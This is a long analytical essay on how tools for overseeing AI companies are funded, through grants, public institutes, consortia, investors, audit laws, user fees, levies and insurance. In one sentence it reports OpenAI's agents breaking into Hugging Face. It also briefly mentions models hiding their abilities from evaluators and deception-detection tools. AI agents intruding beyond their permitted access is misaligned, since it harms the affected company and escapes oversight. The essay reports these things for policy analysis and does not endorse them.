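Someone other than an AI company can pay the fixed cost, *F*, of an oversight tool without waiting for sales. Foundations, governments, groups of companies and investors already do this, on different terms.

| Source of money | Who decides | What it usually pays for | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic grants | A foundation's grantmakers | New projects and growing organisations | Often one or two years |
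| Public institute | Ministers set the budget and staff choose the work | Engineers, and the tools the institute needs | Until a government cuts it |
| Public research infrastructure | A science agency's reviewers | Equipment that many researchers share | The length of the award |
| Focused research organisation | Donors approve a goal and the team plans the work | One tool or dataset | About five years |
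| Industry consortium | Member companies and other donors | Tools that several members need | An agreed term |
| Maintenance fund | The fund's staff | Repairs, testing and security | Months to a few years |
| Venture capital | Investors and founders, then customers | Whatever will sell | Until the company is profitable, sold or broke |

### Grants and the shortage of grantmakers

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, estimates that Coefficient gave $400 million for AI safety in 2025 and will give $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient's staff usually find grantees through their own research. When they invite applications, the grants tend to be short. For AI governance projects,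 Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* offered $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. Two years at the top rate would cover a third of the cost of the $12 million tool in the opening example.

Groups the foundation knows well can get much more. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators. A grant that pays for a standing team keeps experienced people available when something goes wrong.

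Small grants can start a large organisation. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes how four people who distributed money through its website gave $143,000 in August 2023 to start Timaeus, which studies how models change during training. Timaeus later merged with another group, Resolution, and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the foundation's largest AI safety grant. Manifund chose this example while raising money for itself. The second grant shows that another funder liked the work, but not that an overseer has used it to find a fault.

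Coefficient Giving now has more money than its staff have time to give away. In a 2026 recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, the foundation predicts that a new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in the first year. Without that hire, the money usually goes unspent for another year. The foundation had also closed an open call for proposals so that its staff could spend more time looking for people to found new organisations.

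A commenter on the post found this hard to believe. He named five organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that he thought could put another $10 million to good use. He also asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't hire temporary grantmakers, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does. That fund's grantmakers investigate for a month or two and then move millions of dollars to groups like these. Coefficient Giving replied that a good group may still be short of money because it doesn't want to depend on one donor, or because its next project may be less valuable than its last. It added that a group's request may be waiting in a queue, which concedes most of the commenter's point.

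The shortage of staff is especially bad for small tools. A grantmaker who gives out $30 million a year gives out about $130,000 every working day. Suppose a tool's maintainers ask her for $50,000, as the maintainers of Inspect Evals did, and checking the request takes two days. In that time she could have arranged $260,000 of other grants. Even if the small grant did three times as much good per dollar, she would do more good by ignoring the request.

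Small requests therefore need a funder that can check them with little effort. According to the bulletin, Coefficient Giving's average AI safety grant in 2025 was about $1.8 million, while Manifund made 234 grants averaging $26,000. More grantmakers would help too. MATS's *Coefficient Giving* describes a training placement where fellows help investigate grants for the foundation's technical safety team, which gave more than $150 million in 2025.

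### Engineers on a public payroll

A public institute can hire engineers to build a tool and keep them on after the first release. The UK AI Security Institute had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025. Ministers set the total, and the institute's staff decide most of what to build. The engineers who built Inspect, its best-known tool, worked for the same organisation as many of the tool's users, so they avoided the problem Matuschak describes, where toolmakers never see their tools in serious use.

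The institute also gives grants. Its early scheme for research on AI's effects on society offered up to £200,000 a project, and its Alignment Project offers up to £1 million. In February 2026 OpenAI promised the Alignment Project $7.5 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026). Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit that connects donors with scientific projects, administers the money. Such an arrangement lets an AI company pay for research on AI risks without choosing the researchers.

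These schemes mainly pay for new research, while the upkeep of Inspect Evals was underfunded. Governments can favour new projects, as foundations do, because a minister can announce a research programme more easily than a bug fix.

A public institute's priorities also change with the government's. In February 2025 Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That may have been a reasonable way to concentrate on AI's most dangerous abilities, but an auditor who wants to test hiring software for bias now has less reason to expect the institute's help.

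### A shared computer for studying large models

Some tools are expensive mainly because of the computers they run on. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), based at Northeastern University, lets researchers study the inside of large models without running them on their own computers. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded NDIF $9 million in 2024.

Suppose a researcher wants to remove one feature from Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, and see how its answer changes. She writes a few lines of code on her laptop with NNsight, a free program from the same team. NNsight sends her instructions to a computer that already has the model loaded. That computer runs the model up to the layer she chose, changes the activation there, runs the remaining layers and sends back the result.

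The model has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, so a laboratory might need 16 high-end processors to run it comfortably. At $3 an hour for each processor, keeping the model available all year would cost about $420,000, or $4,200 each if 100 researchers share it. They can share it because one researcher's experiment usually takes seconds, and the processors would otherwise be idle while she thought about the result.

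NSF's reviewers chose the project, and the team that runs it chooses which models to host. It can only host models that their developers have released, so overseers can't use it to examine the private models of OpenAI or Anthropic, but they can test whether a method that works on a small model also works on a large one. In a survey of machine-learning papers, the project's researchers found a widening gap in size between the leading models and those whose internals people study.

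NDIF needs money for as long as people use it, but its NSF award has an end date. Renewal depends on NSF's budget, which the White House proposed to cut by more than half for 2026. Congress rejected a cut anywhere near that large, but a laboratory deciding whether to rely on NDIF has to consider that it could close.

### Lean and the five-year non-profit

A focused research organisation is a non-profit team funded for a fixed period to build one tool or dataset that neither universities nor companies would build. Universities reward researchers for papers, and maintaining a tool produces few papers, while companies need sales. A focused research organisation can hire full-time engineers, as a start-up does, and then give the result away.

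The Lean FRO develops Lean, the proof assistant in which Claude proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Leonardo de Moura started Lean in 2013 at Microsoft Research, where only a few people worked on it. The Lean FRO started in 2023 with help from Convergent Research, a non-profit that sets up such organisations. Its first funders included Simons Foundation International, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and the philanthropist Richard Merkin.

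Lean FRO's *Roadmap* has a plan for each year from August 2023 to July 2026. The organization's staff have improved Lean's speed and documentation and added ways to find proofs automatically. One of these takes a statement about numbers of a fixed size and either proves it or returns a number for which it is false. It could have found the one input that breaks the absolute value function described earlier.

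If the organisation employed 15 people at $200,000 each, it would spend $3 million a year, or $15 million over five years. With 10,000 users, each would have to gain only $300 a year from the improvements to justify the spending. No company could easily collect that $300, since rival proof assistants are free and many of Lean's users are students and academic mathematicians.

In *Report from the FRO*, Breitner (2025) presented a five-year mission to other Lean users. The mission would end in mid-2028 and includes a plan to "steer Lean towards self-sustainability", but how Lean would get there is less clear. Amazon, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all used Lean and could easily cover $3 million a year between them. But each could also wait for the others to pay, as the companies that used OpenSSL did before Heartbleed.

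So the fixed term only postpones the problem of free use. Lean was lucky that AI made machine-checked proofs far more useful during those five years, so it now has rich users with a reason to keep it going. A tool whose 500 users were all grant-funded evaluators would have no rich users to keep it going when the term ended.

A five-year plan also suits problems that change slowly. A proof that was valid in 2023 is still valid, but a 2023 plan for displaying an AI model's features would have needed several rewrites by now. A five-year plan would work better for secure audit software, where the goal is stable and the engineering takes years.

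### Companies that share a tool

Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST) is a non-profit that builds free software for removing harmful material from websites. Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox launched it with several foundations in February 2025. It began with more than $27 million for its first four years, or nearly $7 million a year.

ROOST started from existing software. Discord contributed Osprey, which its staff had built to detect and investigate abuse. If a moderator notices hundreds of new accounts posting the same link, she can use Osprey to look up what else those accounts have done, then write a rule that flags any new account that behaves the same way. The social network Bluesky has since adopted Osprey. ROOST also bought the technology of Cove, a start-up, and turned it into Coop, a free program that moderators use to review reported posts.

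The arrangement works because every large platform has to find images of child abuse, and none of them wins customers by keeping better detection software to itself. Sharing the software saves each of them money and gives small platforms something they could not have afforded to build.

Tools for overseeing AI companies are a harder case. Developers may all want a common way to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, but a consortium is unlikely to build a tool that none of its members wants, such as one that lets outsiders find embarrassing faults in their models. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, did start a fund for outside safety research in 2023, with just over $10 million from companies and foundations, less than half of ROOST's opening budget.

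### Paying for upkeep

Open-source projects repeatedly find it easier to get grants for new features than money to maintain old ones. OpenRefine is a free program for cleaning up messy data, such as a table that spells the same city five ways. OpenRefine's *2026 Funding Update and Budget Direction* (2026) says that funders tend to favour "clearly scoped technical work tied to defined milestones". The project's main grant ended in December 2025, and its developer's contract ended two months later. A $25,000 donation will support the project through 2026. With so little money, its committee chose to keep a managing director and a smaller budget for community support.

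The project behind FreeCAD, a free program for designing mechanical parts, had money to give away but found project grants a poor way to spend it. *FPA grant program 2025 year in review* reports that the project had trouble recruiting people to review applications, and that none of the members who criticised its spending on the forums volunteered. The review proposes cutting the grant programme to €40,000 a year and spending the rest on rewards for fixing bugs and ongoing positions.

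Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency pays for upkeep directly. The federal government set it up as the Sovereign Tech Fund in 2022, and by the end of 2024 the agency had put more than €20 million into about 60 projects. Its staff choose software that many other programs depend on and sign contracts for specific improvements.

FreeBSD, a free operating system that runs many internet servers, received €686,400 under one contract for work from August 2024 to the end of 2025, or about €40,000 a month. Among other things, the developers changed how they build the system so that anyone can produce an identical copy from the same source code. If someone slipped malicious code into the official copy, it would no longer match the copies other people built. Few users would have paid for this, because the system runs just as well without it.

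Even these contracts end when the agreed work is done. The agency has since begun to pay some maintainers for their time, which comes closer to what OpenRefine needs. But it looks for very widely used software, and oversight tools seldom have that many users. A harness with a few hundred users would look unimportant by that measure, even if the whole public benefited from the tests run with it. A maintenance fund for oversight tools would have to judge them by the external benefit, *E*, which is much harder to measure than downloads.

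### When investors pay

Investors who expect a large market can provide much more money than a small grant does. Promptfoo, a start-up that made a free program for testing AI applications and sold a version to businesses, raised $23.6 million (SiliconANGLE, 2026). That is about 470 times what Inspect Evals was asking for.

Investors expect the companies they fund to serve whoever will pay. Promptfoo's business customers wanted to know whether an AI assistant would leak their data or follow instructions hidden in an email. Overseers want to know that too, but they also want to know whether a model hides its abilities from evaluators, and a bank has no particular reason to pay for that test. Similarly, Goodfire's customers mostly want better models.

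Investors also want to sell their shares eventually, and the buyer may be an AI developer. OpenAI has bought two toolmakers since late 2025, and the two companies' outside users had very different experiences.

Neptune made software that recorded how a model changed during training, down to individual layers. If a model suddenly got worse three weeks into training, a researcher could use Neptune's charts to find where the trouble began. Neptune reported on its website that more than 60,000 AI researchers had adopted the software, including some at OpenAI (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In December 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy the company and build the tool into its own training software.

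Outside users had three months to leave Neptune, which gave them a program to export their records, guides to moving to several rival products, and refunds for unused time (Neptune, 2025). The company closed the hosted service in March 2026 and then permanently deleted the remaining data, according to *Neptune's Service shutdown overview*. It also planned to delete the files that customers running Neptune on their own computers would need to reinstall it.

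Most users could switch to a rival, so they lost time but could keep working. If 10,000 users each spent a day moving, at $600 a day, the move cost them $6 million, none of which Neptune or OpenAI had to pay. An auditor could lose more, because if a developer had kept its training records only in Neptune and missed the deadline, nobody could now use them to find out when a fault first appeared.

Promptfoo's users kept their tool after OpenAI (2026) announced in March 2026 that it was buying the company. OpenAI said it would put the technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses that use AI agents, and promised to keep developing the free version. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* adds that OpenAI pledged to support existing customers. In April, Promptfoo still had the same permissive licence and worked with models from Anthropic and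 other rivals.

This time, users of OpenAI's own hosted testing product, Evals, had to move. In June OpenAI (2026) told them to switch to Promptfoo and recreate their tests by hand. It warned that some scores might differ in Promptfoo and that users should check any test in which one model grades another. Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown*, reports that existing users had read-only access to their tests from 31 October and that the final shutdown date was 30 November. He points out that forgetting to move is dangerous for companies because a test that never runs can be harder to notice than one that fails.

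The licence explains much of the difference between the two purchases. If OpenAI abandoned Promptfoo, anyone could copy the code and keep developing it, although someone would have to pay for the upkeep. Outsiders couldn't do that with Neptune's service. Overseers choosing a tool should therefore check whether they could keep running it, and reading its old records, without the company that made it.

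An open licence does not make a tool's owner neutral. OpenAI now decides what goes into the main version of a program that people use to compare its models with its competitors'. Anthropic did the opposite when it handed Petri to Meridian Labs. The risk goes beyond testing software. OpenAI also explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Goodfire later became one of OpenAI's outside assessors, which it could hardly have done as a subsidiary.

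### Whether money is still the limit

The funders in the AI safety bulletin gave about $550 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. These totals are rough, because some money passes through two funders and several figures are guesses. They cover policy, training and research as well as tools. But if 20 oversight tools each needed $2 million a year, together they would cost $40 million a year, about 2 percent of the 2026 total.

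Far more money may come from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI and expects to spend more than $1 billion on all its programmes over a year. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* says the foundation is finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. Those grants have to cover biological threats, computer security and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety. For model safety, Zaremba wants independent institutions that evaluate models, and public infrastructure for verifying that companies deploy them safely. These could include many of the tools described here.

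The foundation has already applied the underbuilding argument to public scientific data. It is supporting more than $125 million in grants on the grounds that some valuable datasets will never exist because no single institution has enough reason to pay for them. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) gives the example of a project that will publish data on how the body absorbs small molecules, which any drug company could then use. The same problem applies to a shared set of tests for AI models, which many institutions could use but no single one has enough reason to fund.

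Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 created even larger sums on paper. Canelakes (2026) calculates in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the company's new Public Benefit Fund holds shares worth about $74 billion at the 23 November price. Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in shares to charity, and the company's matching gifts would add roughly $53 billion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, but the company's filing describes these pledges as revocable.

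Little of this money will reach toolmakers soon. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. They can also put shares in a donor-advised fund, an account for future gifts with no payout deadline. The Public Benefit Fund has no announced timetable and may not be meant for oversight. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026), Anthropic said that its safety and interpretability research would continue inside the company and that the fund would make other kinds of giving possible.

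Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. If AI shares fell by half, evaluators could lose donors just as developers were looking for costs to cut. An evaluator funded by Anthropic shareholders also has a conflict of interest, because finding a serious fault in a Claude model might make its donors poorer. Coefficient Giving's main funders were early investors in Anthropic, though Pollard writes that they moved that stake into a non-profit to avoid profiting from it.

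Money is now seldom the main limit for a well-known group with a large plan. Grantmakers' time is scarcer than money, and so are people who can build good tools, as Matuschak found with interfaces. Maintainers of small tools can still run out of money, because almost no funder with a large budget has time to consider them.

An endowment could help with that. If a donor gave $12 million to maintain a collection of tests, and the maintainers invested it outside the AI industry and spent 4 percent a year, they would have $480,000 a year without having to reapply. That is about what Arcadia's team of three cost. The donor would have to choose a tool likely to last, such as a harness, because the money would keep coming even if the tool became obsolete.

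## Creating buyers through audit laws, fees and purchase commitments

Instead of covering a tool's fixed cost with a grant, a government or foundation can try to increase the number of users, *n*, or the price they will pay, *p*, until sales cover the fixed cost. In the earlier estimate, 530 users paying $20,000 each would leave the seller of a $12 million oversight tool $1.4 million short. If a new law led audit firms to hire another 70 people who needed the tool, sales would make up the difference.

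### What the new laws require

Illinois was the first American state to make AI developers hire outside auditors. Its governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. It applies to "large frontier developers", companies that have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model and whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year.

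From January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these companies to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in certain ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon. Each year the company must also hire an independent auditor to check its compliance. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the rules, the company's internal controls and the methods of the audit.

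This is an audit of the company's compliance, and the auditor doesn't have to test a model herself. Suppose a developer's framework promises that it will test each new model for help with biological weapons and hold back any model that scores above 40 percent. The auditor has to check whether the developer ran the test and acted on the score. She would want the evaluation harness's logs and software for searching them, but she could do her job without looking at the model's activations. So the law is likely to create more demand for record-keeping and transcript readers than for interpretability tools. Because developers write their own frameworks, a vague framework would give the auditor little to check.

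Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three state laws, which have much in common. The table adds the EU's AI Act.

| Law | Work that needs tools | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Risk assessments of new models; incident reports within 15 days | No outside audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar assessments; incident reports within 72 hours | No outside audit |
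| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar assessments; incident reports within 72 hours | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Evaluations of the most capable general-purpose models | The European Commission, which can test a model or appoint experts to do so |

The EU law is the only one of the four that directly requires good tools. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to try to make them misbehave. A developer that relied on outdated software could be breaking the law, although somebody has to decide what counts as the state of the art. The Act will also require high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to log their operation automatically. These logs could help auditors of everyday systems, who now depend on fragile scrapers, if the auditors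 can get them.

California and New York do not yet have a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework, as the law firm Akerman points out. New York has set up an office to receive the reports, and in September 2026 it announced the office's first full-time hire, a deputy director (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office is too small to buy much software.

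### The cheapest report that passes

A developer that has to hire an auditor needs a report that satisfies the law, and that report may cost less than one that would find the developer's faults. Suppose one firm charges $300,000 to read documents and interview staff, while another charges $1 million because it also reruns a sample of the developer's tests. If the law accepts both reports, the developer saves $700,000 by choosing the first firm. The second firm must drop its tests or lose the business, and in either case it stops buying testing tools.

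Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a working auditor, argues that a credible audit market would keep careless firms from undercutting careful ones. The reasoning is sound, though auditors like him would benefit from such a market. A standard that required every auditor to rerun some tests would remove the careless firms' price advantage.

The Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have such standards, but frontier AI auditors are still developing theirs. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified firms, because accountants may not understand AI safety and safety researchers may never have done a formal audit. In the short run, the shortage could keep audit prices high enough for firms to pay for good tools. It could also lead the state to accept whatever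 the available firms can do.

Auditors also need records to examine. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late unless companies record events as they happen. A developer that did not save its test logs in March cannot recreate them for an auditor in December, especially if it has since changed the model.

To protect auditors' independence, the Illinois law bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars payment that depends on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can hire a different one next year. An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient even if she owns no shares and receives a fixed fee.

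### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict, since auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could lose it for false reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The Illinois law has no limit on consecutive years.

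The system worked badly anyway. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors would sell a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the required measurements.

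The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They left 240 under the old system and made four changes for the other 233:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
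- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To measure honesty under the old system, the researchers also sent engineers to some of those plants without warning the auditors. At the plants they checked, 29 percent of the audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many were just below the limit, where they looked plausible and attracted little attention. The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from finding more honest auditors.

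The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor whose work nobody rechecks can keep a higher fee without taking more measurements, and rechecks are weaker if plants can still reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract. So paying auditors more might not lead them to buy better instruments unless somebody also checks their work.

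### Choosing auditors for AI companies

A regulator could copy most of this system by assigning each developer an auditor from an approved list, paying the auditor from a common fund, and hiring a second firm to repeat a fifth of the tests. The second firm would need a compatible test harness, the original logs and access to the same version of the model, so the rechecks would create demand for shared tools.

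This is harder for AI audits than for pollution audits because competent auditors may disagree about whether an AI safeguard is adequate, whereas two laboratories can measure the same sulphur dioxide and compare the result with a legal limit. Rechecks would therefore work best for tests with clear scores. Random assignment also requires enough qualified firms, and there may be only a few in 2028, some of which already work for the developers.

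The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced in July 2026. It would make the largest developers hire verifiers licensed by the Department of Commerce, according to Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*. The department could revoke a careless firm's licence, but the developer would apparently still choose among the licensed firms, as plants did in Gujarat. AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

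The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators and make them independent of developers. It says that safety claims rest entirely on tests by developers or by firms they chose. This is overstated, since government institutes also test models, though they usually need the developer's cooperation.

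Companies deciding whether to build audit software also face political uncertainty. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes an earlier House draft that would have restricted state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would also override them. Illinois could accept a federal audit of equal strength in place of its own, so demand for audits might survive a change of law. But an investor asked to fund a product for 2028 can't yet know which audits the product will have to support.

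### User fees at the US drug regulator

An industry can also pay its regulator directly. Until 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relied on taxes to pay for reviewing new drugs, and companies complained of long waits. Congress then let the agency charge them. In the 2026 fiscal year, a company paid about $4.7 million to submit an application that included clinical data, plus annual fees for approved drugs. The FDA uses the money to hire reviewers and in return commits to deadlines, which it negotiates with the industry every five years.

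*Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities*, a 2002 report by Congress's audit office, found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose from 3.1 percent in the eight years before the fees to 3.5 percent in the eight years after, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance.

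Fees now cover about two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs, and critics worry that the agency treats the industry as its customer. The fees are safer than the old arrangement in Gujarat because a company pays the same amount whether or not the FDA approves its drug, and it can't take its application to a more lenient American regulator. The industry's influence comes mostly through negotiating how the fees are spent. For the first ten years, the FDA could spend them only on reviewing drugs before approval, which companies wanted, and not on monitoring for harm afterwards. If AI developers negotiated how a regulator spent their fees, they might similarly fund quick evaluations but not tools for finding faults after release.

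New York and Illinois already plan to charge large frontier developers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* divides the full cost of administering the law among them in "pro rata shares", with no fixed limit, and Illinois will do the same. The charges could pay for software that state staff use, but probably not for tools that outside evaluators need.

### What a levy would raise

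A separate levy could pay for shared tools. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion a quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). At that rate, the two companies would take in $108 billion a year. A levy of 0.05 percent, or 50 cents on every $1,000 of revenue, would raise $54 million a year, with $34 million from Anthropic and $20 million from OpenAI. That would cover the $40 million annual cost of the 20 oversight tools in the earlier example.

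The levy is harder to apply to Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, earns most of its revenue from advertising. Alphabet's revenue was more than $400 billion in 2025, so at the same rate it would owe over $200 million, nearly four times as much as Anthropic and OpenAI together. A levy on AI revenue alone would be fairer, but Alphabet would have to say how much of its search income comes from AI. Charging by the computing power used in training would avoid that problem, but it would give developers a reason to understate how much they used.

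The levy's income would also rise and fall with the industry's revenue. If that revenue halved, the levy would raise $27 million, too little for all 20 tools, so the fund would need a reserve. It would also need rules about who decides what to buy. The Consolidated Audit Trail became expensive partly because the regulator that set its requirements paid none of the bill. A board of overseers spending developers' money could overspend for the same reason unless it had a fixed budget.

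### Promising to buy a tool that doesn't exist

In an advance purchase commitment, a sponsor promises to buy a product, or to top up its price, if someone makes one that meets a certain standard. For the oversight tool in the opening example, a foundation could promise to buy 600 licences at $20,000 each. A company confident of meeting the standard could then spend $12 million on the tool without worrying that a small market or a competitor's copy would leave it with a loss.

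The best-known case is a vaccine against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in young children. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to a fund to help poor countries buy it. Participating manufacturers agreed to supply the vaccine for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose, and the fund paid them another $3.50 a dose for roughly the first fifth of the doses. A company that promised 30 million doses a year could receive up to $225 million from the fund. If it sold all 300 million doses over the ten years, it would earn about $1.3 billion, including the fund's payments.

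GSK and Pfizer signed up in 2010. Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder, economists who helped develop the idea, report in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020) that the vaccine reached more than 150 million children. Coverage in the poor countries caught up with the world average about five years sooner than for a rotavirus vaccine that had no such commitment, though the two vaccines also differed in other ways. Both companies had nearly finished developing their vaccines before they signed, so the money mainly encouraged them to build factories. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, argued that the commitment overpaid companies already earning large profits from the vaccine in rich countries.

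An oversight tool is harder to specify in advance than a vaccine. The vaccine's sponsors could list the bacterial strains it had to cover and rely on the World Health Organization to judge its safety and quality. A sponsor who wants a tool that detects deception in the models of 2030 doesn't know how those models will work. It could require the tool to find hidden objectives in specially trained models, but a toolmaker might pass with a trick that works only on such models, like the text search in Anthropic's auditing game. Keeping the test models secret would help, though they might still differ from models that became deceptive in ordinary training. A prize has the same problem, and it doesn't pay for upkeep because the winner is paid only once. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which gave its winner $4 million in 2025 for software that finds and repairs security flaws, worked well because the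 organisers had planted flaws and so knew what the software should find. Purchase commitments and prizes therefore suit tools with a stable, testable goal, such as a secure enclave for running an evaluator's tests, but are a poor way to fund open-ended interpretability research.

### When an insurer wants an inspection

Insurers sometimes pay for inspections because they lose money when their customers have accidents. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sent engineers to examine the boilers it insured, since an inspection cost much less than an explosion. Insurers could likewise pay for inspections of AI models if developers have to compensate the people their models harm.

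Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $100 million, and there is a 2 percent chance each year of a claim that large. An inspection that costs $400,000 and cuts the chance to 1 percent saves the insurer $1 million a year on average, so the insurer has good reason to pay for it. Now suppose the inspection instead reduces the annual chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. This saves society $5 million a year on average, but the insurer saves only $50,000 because its payout is capped at $100 million, so it won't buy the inspection. Even for smaller accidents, the insurer may hesitate if the developer can take its improved safety record to a cheaper insurer the next year.

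The new state laws add little to developers' liability. Neither New York nor Illinois lets injured people sue for a violation, though they can still sue under other laws. Each state can fine a developer at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The duty of care in the Senate draft that Stan describes could matter more. A court might decide that a careful developer would have run a certain test, and insurers would then want proof that their customers had run it. Liability can also discourage inspection, because a report showing that a developer knew about a fault and didn't fix it would be strong evidence against the developer.

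A few insurers already require tests. Munich Re and Armilla, which sells cover through the Lloyd's market in London, assess how well a model performs before insuring it against errors or a drop in performance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, links its insurance to a standard for AI agents that requires outside testing at least every three months. These policies mainly protect businesses that sell or use AI, so the tests check for leaked data, false answers and harmful advice. Software such as Promptfoo already serves the market for such tests.

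Other insurers avoid the risk. Since January 2026, standard clauses have let American insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. An insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to inspect for it. The largest developers can buy only limited cover. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the $1 billion in damage that the state laws set as a threshold for catastrophic risk.
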